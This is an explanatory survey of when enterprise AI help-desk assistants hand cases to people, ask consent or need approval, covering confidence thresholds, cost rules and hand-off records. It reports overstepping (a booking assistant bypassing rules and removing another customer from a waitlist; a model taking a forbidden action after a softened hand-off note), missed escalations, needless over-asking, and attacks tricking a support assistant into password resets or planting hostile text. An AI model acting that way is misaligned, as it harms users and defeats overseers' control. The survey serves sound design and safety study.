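# Human hand-off and user permission in enterprise AI help-desk assistants that take automated actions

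## What do these assistants do, and where do people come in?

An AI help-desk assistant is software that talks with a company's employees about their IT problems and can take action to fix them, such as restarting a service, resetting an account or giving someone access to an application. It runs on a large language model, a type of AI that interprets and produces ordinary language. People come in when the assistant passes a case to a human support worker or needs someone's permission before it changes anything. Companies have to decide when each of these should happen. The decision matters because a wrong action can lock an employee out of her account or let a stranger into it, while a wrong answer usually only wastes her time.

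### The help desk

An IT help desk is the team that employees contact when a computer, program or account stops working, or when they need something new, such as a software licence. Many companies call its technicians analysts. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Support Specialists*, these technicians diagnose problems, write down what users report, guide users through the recommended steps, install equipment and software, and alert managers to major or recurring faults. About 725,000 people in the United States held such jobs in 2023.

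Each request becomes a ticket, which records who asked, what is wrong, how urgent it is and what anyone has tried so far. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) describes the routine of a few years ago as simple and slow. A user submitted a ticket, and someone in the IT team eventually picked it up and fixed the problem.

Larger help desks divide their work into tiers. Tier 1 handles first contact and familiar problems such as forgotten passwords, printers and basic software installation. In Tier 2, more experienced staff investigate what Tier 1 could not solve, and Tier 3 consists of specialists or developers who know a product in depth. Most tickets should go no further than Tier 1. Moss Landing Marine Laboratories' *IT Helpdesk Ticket Assignment Guidelines*, the rules of one university help desk, gives the expected share as 70 to 80%. Help desks were passing difficult cases upwards long before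 AI, and an assistant that handles routine tickets in effect adds another tier below the human ones.

Much of the routine work follows a runbook. *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures*, a guidance page from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines a runbook as a documented process for achieving a specific outcome. The simplest runbook is a checklist. A proper one also lists the tools and special permissions the job requires, how to handle errors, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. AWS advises companies to automate their runbooks over time, starting with the short ones that staff use often.

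An automated runbook performs the same steps whenever someone starts it. A language model can work out from an employee's own words which procedure she needs, and in some systems it also writes the steps. In Zendesk's support software, one component identifies the request and another runs workflows that the customer's administrators built beforehand. During five weeks of early access, 300 customers ran 6 million workflows, according to Salivio (2026) in *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks*. When the model generates the commands itself, nobody has read them in advance, so the checks made before they run matter more.

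To do any of this, the assistant needs connections to other systems. An identity system holds employees' accounts, sign-in methods, and group memberships, which usually determine which applications each person can open. A device management system keeps track of company laptops and can install software on them or restart them remotely. A knowledge base holds help articles and often old tickets. In BizTech's *Autonomous Service* (2026), the industry analyst Chirag Mehta observes that many tickets look routine at first but require context from several of these systems at once. For example, an employee who reports "I can't log in" may have mistyped a password, or the security team may have deliberately disabled the account an hour ago.

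### From answering to acting

Ward writes that for many businesses, the first AI on the help desk was a basic chatbot. IBM, which sells AI help-desk systems, gives examples of both answering and acting in its explanatory page *AI service desk*. An employee who asks how to connect to a VPN (a virtual private network, which encrypts the link between a laptop and a company's internal network) can receive step-by-step instructions for her own device. The same kind of system can also reset a password, update a record or provide access directly. Engineers call systems that take such actions "agentic". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, released with agencies from four other countries, applies the term to systems whose agents use language models to reason, plan, decide and act on their own.

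An employee who follows a chatbot's instructions carries out every step herself, so she can stop when a step looks wrong or comes at a bad moment. When an assistant carries out the steps instead, that safeguard is lost unless someone designs it into the system.

Suppose an employee working from home cannot connect to the VPN, so she opens a chat window and reports the problem to the assistant. This is ordinary work for an assistant. ServiceNow, a large vendor of software for IT departments, lists VPN trouble alongside password resets and software provisioning in a demonstration of its product.

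The assistant first interprets the message by assigning it a problem type and a priority, and perhaps by asking when the trouble began. It then diagnoses the problem by gathering evidence from the user's computer. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Amazon tried out on 100 company computers. Its diagnostic tools check, among other things, the time since the last restart, missing security updates, the busiest programs, free disk space and the network connection. VIGIL next searches help articles and cases that support engineers resolved earlier, then uses them to draw up a plan, one step at a time. This is the natural point for a person to see the plan, while it is still a proposal.

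After that, the assistant acts by calling a tool that changes something, then verifies the result. For the VPN, the proper test is whether she can now reach the internal network, since a restart command that runs without an error is weak evidence of a fix. VIGIL verifies after each step and changes the plan or escalates if the machine's state gets worse. Where it can, it picks actions it can undo. If the fix worked, the assistant records what it did and closes the ticket, ideally after the employee confirms the problem is gone. If the check fails, it returns to diagnosis.

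One user in the VIGIL trial reported that an application kept crashing. Within about 37 seconds, the system traced the fault to a background process that was taking up memory, found a matching solution and restarted a service. A person can't usefully supervise work this fast just by watching. For a person to have a say, the assistant has to stop and wait at a point that someone chose beforehand.

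### Five possible actions

In the VPN case, the assistant can respond in at least five ways, which differ greatly in what they put at risk.

| Action | What it changes | If it was the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the connection logs | Nothing, though the logs may reveal where and when she has been working | The assistant has wasted a few seconds |
| (b) Restart a network service on her laptop | Her connections drop and come back | A call or a download breaks off |
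| (c) Reinstall the VPN client and reboot | The software on her laptop, and everything she has open | She loses unsaved work, and if the installation fails she is worse off than before |
| (d) Reset her second login factor | The phone app or security key that backs up her password no longer counts, and whoever is in the chat can register a new one | If that person is an impostor, the impostor has her account |
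| (e) Add her to a privileged access group | What she can reach on the company's systems, until someone removes her | She can open systems she never needed, and so can anyone who steals her login |

The same action can be much riskier on one system than on another. Restarting a network service on her laptop is a small matter, but restarting it on the shared VPN server would cut off every colleague who is working remotely. An action can also fix the problem and still be wrong. If the company admits only certain groups to the VPN, adding her to a group with broad permissions may well make the error message disappear. The assistant's check would pass and the ticket would close, but she would keep the extra access.

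Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that attackers had seized Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's public-facing AI support assistant into resetting passwords, an action similar to (d). The attackers said the trick failed on every account with a second login factor, which is the protection that action (d) resets. Meta said it had resolved the issue.

### Hand-off, consent and approval

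People in the industry tend to speak of keeping "humans in the loop", and the phrase covers arrangements that have little in common.

Escalation is the decision that a case should go to a person. The hand-off is the transfer of the whole case, after which an analyst is responsible for it instead of the assistant. In the ServiceNow product, the assistant scores its own proposed answer. If the score falls below a set threshold, the assistant reassigns the ticket to a person or team and includes the history of what it has already tried. Handing off the case protects the requester, the employee who asked for help, from an assistant that continues after misreading her problem or without the tools to solve it. For example, if the logs show that the security team blocked her account overnight after a suspicious login, an analyst has to take over, even if someone gives the assistant permission to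 continue.

When an assistant asks for user consent, it keeps the case. The requester approves or refuses a single action on her own device, account or data, and the assistant continues from there. VIGIL asks for consent before actions that its rules class as moderately risky, and it explains the action's purpose and effects in plain language. Consent protects the requester from harm that only she can foresee. For example, she may know that a four-minute reboot would make her late for a client presentation that starts in three minutes. Action (c) is the clearest case for asking for consent.

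Her consent provides no safeguard for action (e), because she gains from the extra access and an impostor would agree just as readily. The assistant needs authorisation, which is approval from someone entitled to grant the access or to change a shared system. Often this is the system owner, the person or team with authority over the application, the data or the group of accounts. In IBM's example, an employee in finance asks for a reporting tool, her manager approves, and the system then gives her access at once. Authorisation protects the company against access that people should not have, and protects colleagues against changes to systems they depend on. It cannot replace the user's consent, because the owner of an access group does not know whether this is a good time to restart the user's laptop.

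Analysts may also approve an assistant's work without taking over the case. ServiceNow lets a company run its assistant in a supervised mode, in which a person approves each resolution before the assistant posts it, or in an autonomous mode without that step. The analyst's review is meant to catch a wrong diagnosis or a bad fix. It does not authorize the access a requester wants unless the analyst also has the authority to grant it.

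Consent and authorisation both work through a permission gate, a point where an action cannot run until a named person approves it. The agencies behind the joint guidance want a human to approve high-impact actions. CyberScoop reported that the agencies leave it to the system's designers, not the AI agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact.

ServiceNow recently fixed a fault that made these arrangements easy to confuse. Its assistant wrote every ticket note from a template meant for proposed solutions, even when it was asking the requester a question or reassigning the ticket to a person. An analyst who opened such a ticket could easily have read a request for help as a finished answer.

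### Two ways to fail

An assistant can fail by acting when it should have stopped, or by stopping or asking so often that it saves nobody any work. The same list of ServiceNow corrections contains one fault of each kind. The part of the assistant that submits catalogue requests, including those for software access, had been running with every role of the session that invoked it. A privileged user, or hostile text planted in the assistant's input, could therefore have submitted requests at that level of privilege. The other fault was in a privacy check, which mistook harmless details, such as the caller's own signature, for exposed personal data, so the assistant handed over tickets it would otherwise have resolved.

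An assistant can overreach, or go beyond what the user asked for, even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian consumer case in which an AI assistant was asked to book gym classes. It made changes in the booking system that let it reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. Access rights alone will not prevent overreach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a help-desk assistant may be allowed to reinstall software on company laptops, but it should not do so for an employee who only wanted to know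 whether the VPN was down.

An assistant can also ask for permission or hand off cases too often. This failure gets less attention than the opposite one, probably because it doesn't make the news. If the assistant asks before it opens each log file, the requester might as well follow written instructions. If it hands every VPN case to an analyst, it does little more than fill in a ticket. Questions can also compete for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models AI agents in general, several of which may be waiting for the same person. It shows that an agent with plenty of other work can have reason to ask sooner, which increases the demand on that person. The model is not about IT support, but a help desk where a few analysts are responsible for hundreds of conversations seems to have much the same structure.

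Asking users for permission more often does not reliably make agents safer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial AI agents, warns that constant prompts wear people down until they ignore warnings or grant more than they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment, also on agents in general, in which participants could set rules in advance and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. When it asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request.

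## How does an assistant decide to hand a case to a person?

An assistant usually hands a case to a person when any one of several conditions is met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook on AI agents, gives the typical rule that an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than the agent may spend on its own. The book also lists safety rules and tasks outside the agent's scope as reasons to escalate. On a help desk, an irreversible action may need only permission, not a hand-off.

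Joining the conditions with "or" increases unnecessary hand-offs. Suppose an assistant has six triggers, and each fires in 3% of the conversations that do not need a person. If these false alarms are independent, about 17% of those conversations will reach an analyst anyway. Each new trigger catches some cases that the others miss but also adds false alarms, so how each one works matters a good deal.

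### Requests, topics and rules

The most obvious trigger is a user's request for a person. An assistant can detect this by matching phrases such as "speak to someone" or by using a language model to classify each message. NatWest, a British bank, uses a language model in a chat assistant that sorts customers' reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate component that looks for customers who want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to a better route, such as a specialist team's phone line.

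Phrase matching easily goes wrong in IT support, because "agent" can also mean a kind of software that runs on company laptops, and an employee who writes "I spoke to someone yesterday" is not asking for a person. A language model should handle both cases better. The company must still decide what happens when an employee types "human please" before the assistant has tried anything. Making employees ask twice keeps some easy cases away from analysts, but it irritates everyone who meant the first request.

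To detect that a topic is out of scope, the assistant sorts each message into a fixed list of categories and hands the case to a person if the category is not one it may handle. This is least reliable for short, vague messages. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had several language models sort 1,000 tickets from a public IT collection into eight categories. In seven of eight set-ups, the most common confusion between two categories was wrongly labelling tickets "Miscellaneous". One model put 72 access problems there, including a garbled request for help with passwords. Another set-up labelled 80 access requests as hardware, including one for a Visual Studio licence. Gupta was studying which queue a ticket should join, but the same mistakes could cause unnecessary hand-offs. If "Miscellaneous" counts as out of scope, an analyst would receive a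 password problem that the assistant could have solved.

The third trigger is a rule or missing permission that blocks progress. In a telecoms example from *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), an evaluation of customer-service agents, the agent works through the network settings, concludes that a PIN has locked the customer's SIM card, and transfers the customer because it cannot unlock the card. Software can detect this trigger with near certainty when the block is visible in a system, such as when a tool rejects a call or the account record shows that the security team disabled the login.

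A hand-off rule is much less reliable when it has to find its fact in someone's words. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, built keyword detectors for contradictions, missing information and signs of danger in simulated medical cases. The detectors caught all 30 trigger phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases written to avoid the keywords. They also raised false alarms. One treated "no blisters" as a warning sign, and another found a numb arm inside the words "pharmacy, lot number". A help-desk rule that searches for "hacked" would presumably fail the same way, missing "someone else has been in my mailbox" and firing on "I'm not saying I was hacked". The rule should read the account's status instead whenever it is available.

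### Repetition and frustration

When an assistant is acting on a machine, it can easily count repeated failures and stop after a set number of failed checks. Counting is harder in a conversation, because the assistant has to recognise when the requester is raising the same problem in different words.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests this with customer-support dialogues. Its rule calls for escalation once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, whether or not the wording changes. A message that adds a new question, constraint or piece of information doesn't count. The models had to judge whether the agent's last reply followed the rule, and guessing would score about 50%. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 56% when given just the rule, and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69%. GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting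 reached 89%. Putting a simple escalation rule in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a small model can apply it reliably.

Researchers have studied frustration for longer. *Time to Transfer* (2020) defined the task of predicting, turn by turn, when a customer-service chat should move from a chatbot to a human. It used the customer's negative emotions as one sign, along with irrelevant and repeated replies. In *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022), Zhong, Qin and colleagues objected that such predictors neglected the user's state and the cost of labour, and included both in their own.

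An assistant that waits for the user to get angry before handing off tends to act after it has already made a mistake. In a dialogue from *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), a customer describes a skin problem and asks for a recommendation. The chatbot gives an irrelevant answer, and the customer sends two annoyed messages. The annotators marked all three turns, including the bad answer, as points where a human should take over, but an earlier system flagged only the two annoyed messages. That delay wastes a minute of a shop customer's time, but a help-desk assistant might already have rebooted a machine by then.

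Automated ratings of frustration also often differ from human ones. When Atreya and colleagues compared an automated judge's yes-or-no ratings with those of expert testers, the two matched 79 to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about a trigger that must detect frustration during a conversation. Even when frustration is detected correctly, it may not show whether a case needs an analyst. An employee may be furious that her manager hasn't approved a software request, though an analyst can't speed up the approval, while another whose disk is failing may be polite.

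### Where a confidence score comes from

Low confidence is the most general trigger, since it could in principle catch a wrong diagnosis that broke no rule and didn't annoy anyone. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this process doesn't produce a probability that the finished answer is right, so developers have to build a way to estimate it.

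In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared the common ways to score a model's confidence in its answer. The easiest is to have the model write a score next to its answer. A second call to the model can grade the answer instead. A developer can also average the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer, or collect past answers, mark them right or wrong, and train a small predictor on them. The predictor may read only the text or, if the developer hosts the model, its internal activations when it finishes the answer.

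The main test of these scores used questions about short passages, which the model answered correctly 81% of the time. When 95% of the answers let through without review had to be right, the predictor that used the model's internal numbers let through 62% of all answers. Averaged token probabilities let through 15%, a second grading call 0.5%, and the model's own score none.

The model's own score, however, had about a third of the winning predictor's calibration error. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, and a score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The self-score was similar. Over 10,705 answers, it took only eight different values, clustered near the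 model's average accuracy. An escalation threshold needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Simple rescaling can fix a score that ranks them well but runs too high or too low, but it can't fix poor ranking because it doesn't change the order.

How well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones depends on which tokens are averaged. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time when averaged over the answer itself, but only 64% of the time when the average included the surrounding formatting and explanation.

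The thresholds also worked poorly on new material. On six new sets of questions, the model was right less often, and the best predictor could let through only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen for the new material. These results come from one small model answering reading questions, and a larger model might well score its own answers better. Still, a help desk's material changes whenever the company replaces its VPN client or moves its email, and a threshold set before the change may no longer give the same accuracy.

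### The cost rule

Even a perfect estimate doesn't determine where the threshold should be. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives it from the cost of the human labour in a hand-off, $c_l$, and the cost of a wrong action, $c_w$, which is larger. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's proposed action is right, and suppose that a right action costs nothing.

If the assistant acts, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. If it hands over, the cost is $c_l$ in every case. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

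$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

Suppose a hand-off takes 10 minutes of an analyst's time and a wrong action takes 40 minutes to put right. The threshold is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. If a wrong action costs 50 times as much as a hand-off, the threshold rises to 98%. Only the ratio matters, so the company can measure both in minutes, dollars or any other common unit.

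Suppose the assistant's true chance of being right is 70%. At the first set of costs, it should hand the case to a person. But if it overestimates its chance by ten points, its estimate is 80%, which is above the threshold, so it acts.

| True chance of being right | Assistant's estimate | What it does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Hands over | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
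| 70% | 80% | Acts | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 70% | Hands over | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same ten points of overconfidence lose far more than two minutes when errors are more serious. They make an assistant behave as if its threshold were ten points lower. If a hand-off takes 10 minutes and an error loses 500, an assistant that is right 90% of the time but estimates 100% will act, for an expected loss of 50 minutes instead of 10. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more.

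The formula assumes that the analyst is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption in a model of a small AI system that can pass work to a larger one. If the receiver is right with probability $q$, the threshold at the last decision becomes $q - c_l/c_w$ in the notation used here. On a help desk, an analyst who resolves 90% of such cases correctly lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%, so the assistant with a true 70% chance of being right should go ahead after all. This seems a fair adjustment for obscure faults that analysts often get wrong too. It would be a poor reason to let an assistant handle a suspected break-in, because the company wants a person on those cases for reasons other than accuracy.

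The time a hand-off takes also varies. When half the company can't log in, a hand-off might take 20 minutes of waiting and work instead of 10, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Under the formula this is correct, because human attention is scarcer. A company might reasonably object to an assistant that takes more risks during an outage. It would then have to give more weight to errors made during outages, which is also reasonable because a wrong fix can spread.

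When errors are very expensive, the formula sets a threshold that is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant is right at least 98% of the time, a company needs about 150 test cases without an error. If an error costs a thousand times the labour, the threshold is 99.9%, and the company needs about 3,000 such cases. Resetting the second login factor for an impostor probably costs about that much. Hardly any help desk will have 3,000 carefully checked cases of one kind, so for such actions a rule that a person must always approve is easier to defend than any confidence threshold.

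### How eight models behaved

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested whether language models behave as if they had a sensible threshold. They used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Eight models from four families made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a secondary check.

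Most of the prompts contained a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint gave the language model an outside estimate of how reliable its prediction would be. The researchers compared cases with different estimates to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

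The thresholds ran from about 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, so it tended to go ahead even when its prediction was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had the highest, and by the researchers' fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Model size did not reliably predict the threshold. In the Qwen3.5 family the large model was more cautious than the small one, at 81% against 56%, but in the GPT-5 family the smaller nano, at 91%, was more cautious than mini. A company that swapped one of these models for another in the same family could send its analysts too many cases, or fail to send them cases they should have seen, without changing any settings.

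Without the hint, each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. The researchers inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some groups of loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on some groups of comments. An IT assistant with similar errors could look well calibrated on a dashboard while taking too many risks with access requests and escalating printer problems it could have fixed.

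The obvious remedy is to state the penalties in the prompt. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, so a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. They then counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
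| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither the costs nor the extra reasoning alone helped Qwen. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. Together, the two helped both models, but each model still chose wrongly in at least one case out of eight.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, for cost ratios from 2 to 50, and also on the film task, which was not in its training data.

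Without the hint, the share of right choices dropped to about 84%, and to between 48 and 68% at the 4-to-1 cost ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85%. So the training had taught it to apply the formula but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. IT tickets don't come with an accuracy figure, but a company might supply one from its own records, such as how often a given fix has cured a given fault. That may be the experiment's most practical lesson for a help desk. None of the tasks was IT support, all of them were yes-or-no choices, and newer models have since overtaken all eight models tested, so the exact thresholds are of little use to anyone buying an assistant today. The finding that a model's threshold has to be measured, because it can't be predicted from the model's description, seems more durable.

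### The same rule on IT tickets

Gupta's study applies the cost rule to help-desk tickets, but only to the choice of queue. It uses illustrative costs of 0 for a correct route, 1 for sorting by a person and 5 for a wrong route, so automatic routing breaks even when the chance of a correct route is 80%. Gupta held back 9,567 of the 47,837 tickets for testing.

A simple word-counting classifier, trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, sent 15.3% of the test tickets to the wrong queue when it had to route them all. With a threshold, it routed 70.5% of them and left the rest to people. Wrong routes fell to 3.5%, and the average cost fell by 38%.

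The best threshold for this classifier was a score of 0.60, not 0.80, because its scores understated its accuracy. By Gupta's figures, it was right on about 88% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80. With the same costs, the best threshold for a different classifier was 0.90. The 80% in the formula refers to a true probability, so a company that sets its threshold to 0.80 without checking what its product's scores mean may get quite different results.

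The best language model chose the right category for only 47.7% of tickets. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%. Gupta recalibrated its scores on separate tickets, which changed the confidence to 48% on every ticket. This was close to the model's actual accuracy, but a constant score still couldn't show which answers were more likely to be right. At the 80% break-even point, seven of the eight set-ups handed every ticket to a person. The eighth automatically routed 19 out of 1,000, all correctly, but a sample that small shows only that the true success rate is probably above 82%.

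These numbers don't show how well language models can do in IT support. The models were small or old by late 2026, and they saw only category names and at most 24 examples, with no explanation of what "Internal Project" or "Administrative rights" meant at that company. The rule's behavior does carry over. When the scores contained no information, it handed every case to a person, which is safe but expensive.

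### The model proposes, fixed rules decide

If models judge their own limits erratically, a developer can take the final decision away from them. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's customer-service assistant that works this way. One language-model step reads the message, assigns it to one of seven categories and may flag that the customer seems to need a person. The system then gathers help articles and any business rules that match the customer's situation. A second language-model step chooses whether to answer from a particular article, ask a clarifying question or hand the case to a person.

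Ordinary code around both steps counts the clarifying questions and the requests for a person, and applies a fixed policy to these counts. The model can propose a hand-off by flagging the case, but the policy determines whether it happens. The model can also ask the customer questions until the count reaches a set limit. In the VPN case, the policy could allow two questions about the connection and then send the case to an analyst, even if the model proposed a third.

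That last limit addresses a weakness that Zheng and colleagues found in medical simulations, where models often asked a question when they should have called a person. Although the prompt warned that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one, the five models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The best model missed 32%, and asked for clarification in 29% of the cases that required escalation. Zheng and colleagues note that the models often named the danger sign in their written reasons but still chose the milder response.

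Fixed rules can also miss cases that need a person. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the counts reset when the customer changes the subject, so that old questions don't count against a new problem. An employee who moves from the VPN to her email and back might then start again from zero, even though she sees it all as one outage. The developers also leave the company to set the limits, and have not tested which values work best. Their reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 sessions correct after launch, against 79.0% for the older system, but customers had reached the two systems through different entry points. The study shows that the design can run in production, but it did not measure the accuracy of hand-offs separately, so we don't know whether they come at the right moments.

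Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of adding rules, using a controller that combined the model's stated confidence with the three keyword detectors and could overrule the model. Missed escalations fell to between 12 and 24%, but 7 to 17% of the cases that didn't require a person were escalated anyway. For every model, the rules alone did as well as or better than the combination under the study's main weighting, which counts a missed escalation as five times as bad as an unnecessary one. However, the same detectors had failed on every paraphrase, and the cases were synthetic, with one author deciding what counted as correct.

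In Mazza and Levi's program, code does the counting, and a small language model answers only narrow questions about pieces of the conversation. On the three-times rule, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 56% to 82% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 69% to 95%. A rival method that also searches for a program did slightly better with the nano model, at 86%, so the gain probably comes from breaking the rule into parts rather than from one particular way of doing so. This is useful for a help desk because an analyst can look up which narrow question got the wrong answer.

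### Counting right and wrong hand-offs

A decision about escalation can turn out in four ways.

| | The case needs a person | The case doesn't need a person |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant escalates | A warranted hand-off: the security team has blocked the account, and an analyst takes over | An unnecessary hand-off: an analyst restarts a service that the assistant could have restarted |
| The assistant keeps the case | A missed hand-off: the assistant goes on troubleshooting the VPN on a blocked account | A case rightly kept: the assistant restarts the service and the VPN works |

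Precision and recall summarise the table. Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person, and recall is the share of cases needing a person that the assistant escalated. A buyer learns very little from either ratio alone, because an assistant that escalates everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that escalates only a single obvious case may have perfect precision but poor recall.

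NatWest's component for customers in distress scored above 90% on both, across all the main hand-off situations. This is the best measured result for such a system, and it covers important triggers, since missing a sign of vulnerability in a fraud victim is serious. But the bank's researchers tested it with a prepared set of trigger phrases. Experience with keyword detectors in medicine suggests caution, although NatWest uses a language model, which should handle new wordings better. The test also didn't cover wrong diagnoses, which no phrase from the customer would reveal.

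An assistant's precision can be much lower in service than in a test if a smaller share of conversations need a person. An assistant that reaches 90% precision and recall in a test where half the conversations need a person wrongly escalates one in ten of the others. On a help desk where only 50 of every 1,000 conversations need a person, the same assistant would catch 45 of them but also escalate 95 of the other 950. Its precision would be 32%, and about two out of three hand-offs would waste an analyst's time. NatWest's paper doesn't give the share of its test phrases that needed a person, so readers can't work out the precision for its customers.

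Automated judges are unreliable at deciding which hand-offs were warranted. In *MM-tau-p$^2$*, two language models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, often marked the transfer of the customer with the locked SIM card as a failure simply because a human was involved. They also sometimes contradicted themselves on similar conversations with identical instructions. The problem is worst for difficult cases, which are the most likely to need a person. A company that tuned its assistant on these scores would train it to keep the cases it should hand off.

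Missed hand-offs are the hardest to count, because they never reach an analyst's queue. The ticket closes, or the employee gives up and asks a colleague. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people regularly review a sample of the answers the system was most confident about. On a help desk, this would mean analysts reopening some of the tickets the assistant closed by itself.

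## What happens after a hand-off, and when does it repair the failure?

An analyst who takes over a case first has to find out what the assistant has already done. Suppose that in the VPN case the assistant restarted the network service, removed the old VPN client and then failed to install the new one. The requester still can't connect, she has a client call in twenty minutes, and she has already explained the problem. Even an analyst who knows how to fix it may spend most of those twenty minutes working out what state the laptop is in.

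### What the analyst receives

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pass on the original task word for word, what it did and what failed, why it escalated, the state from which someone can resume the task, and suggested next steps. For the VPN case, the record might look like this.

| Part of the record | VPN case |
|---|---|
| Original request | "VPN stopped working this morning, I have a client call at 3" |
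| Steps tried | Read the connection logs; restarted the network service at 14:31, with no effect; tried to reinstall the client |
| Changes already made | Old client removed at 14:34; new client not installed; no change to her account |
| Reason for escalation | The installer failed twice, which is the limit |
| Suggested next step | Install the previous version by hand, and don't reboot before the call ends |

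The hand-off record should include the requester's own words because the assistant may have failed by misreading them. If it mistook a blocked account for a network fault, its summary will also describe a network fault.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) describes a design in which one agent watches another for signs of failure. Its hand-off adds any partial results and a readable account of what the failing agent was attempting, so that the user never has to start over. However, a log of commands and their results is better evidence of what ran on the laptop than an account a language model writes afterwards.

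Commercial products already pass on much of this. An assistant built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can share the full conversation history and all relevant variables when it hands off. In Microsoft's description, the person taking over sees an alert, reviews the history and continues the conversation. In ServiceNow's help-desk product, an analyst who accepts a chat gets a summary that includes the actions taken so far. ServiceNow's *Summarize a chat conversation* advises analysts to check the text the product generates for the ticket. If the ticket moves to another analyst or group, the product can generate a second summary, according to ServiceNow's *Summarize an incident when reassigning it*.

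Sending a record doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out that the documentation for hand-off features from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce shows that context is transferred, but not that the recipient understands it. They propose testing the handover. On a help desk, a quick test would be for the analyst to restate the problem to the requester before changing anything.

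Summaries can also weaken a warning without deleting it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with hand-offs between AI agents. A first model correctly identified an obstacle, such as a document that needed the security team's approval before anyone could send it outside the company. The system then produced a hand-off note for a second model, which couldn't see the original policy and had to choose what to do. The second model took the forbidden action 54% of the time after an ordinary hand-off note, but never when the researchers passed the obstacle on directly. A note could still mention the missing approval but call it a formality.

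The researchers then repaired 64 damaged notes by adding that work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a related test, naming the missing approval without an instruction to stop only lowered the rate from 81% to 73%. The receiver was a language model told to rely on the note. An experienced analyst would probably be more suspicious, though one with forty tickets waiting may rely on it too. For a blocked account, a better note than "login disabled, may need review" would include an instruction not to re-enable the account, the fact that only the security team can do so, and a way for the employee to work until then.

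### Who owns the ticket while it waits

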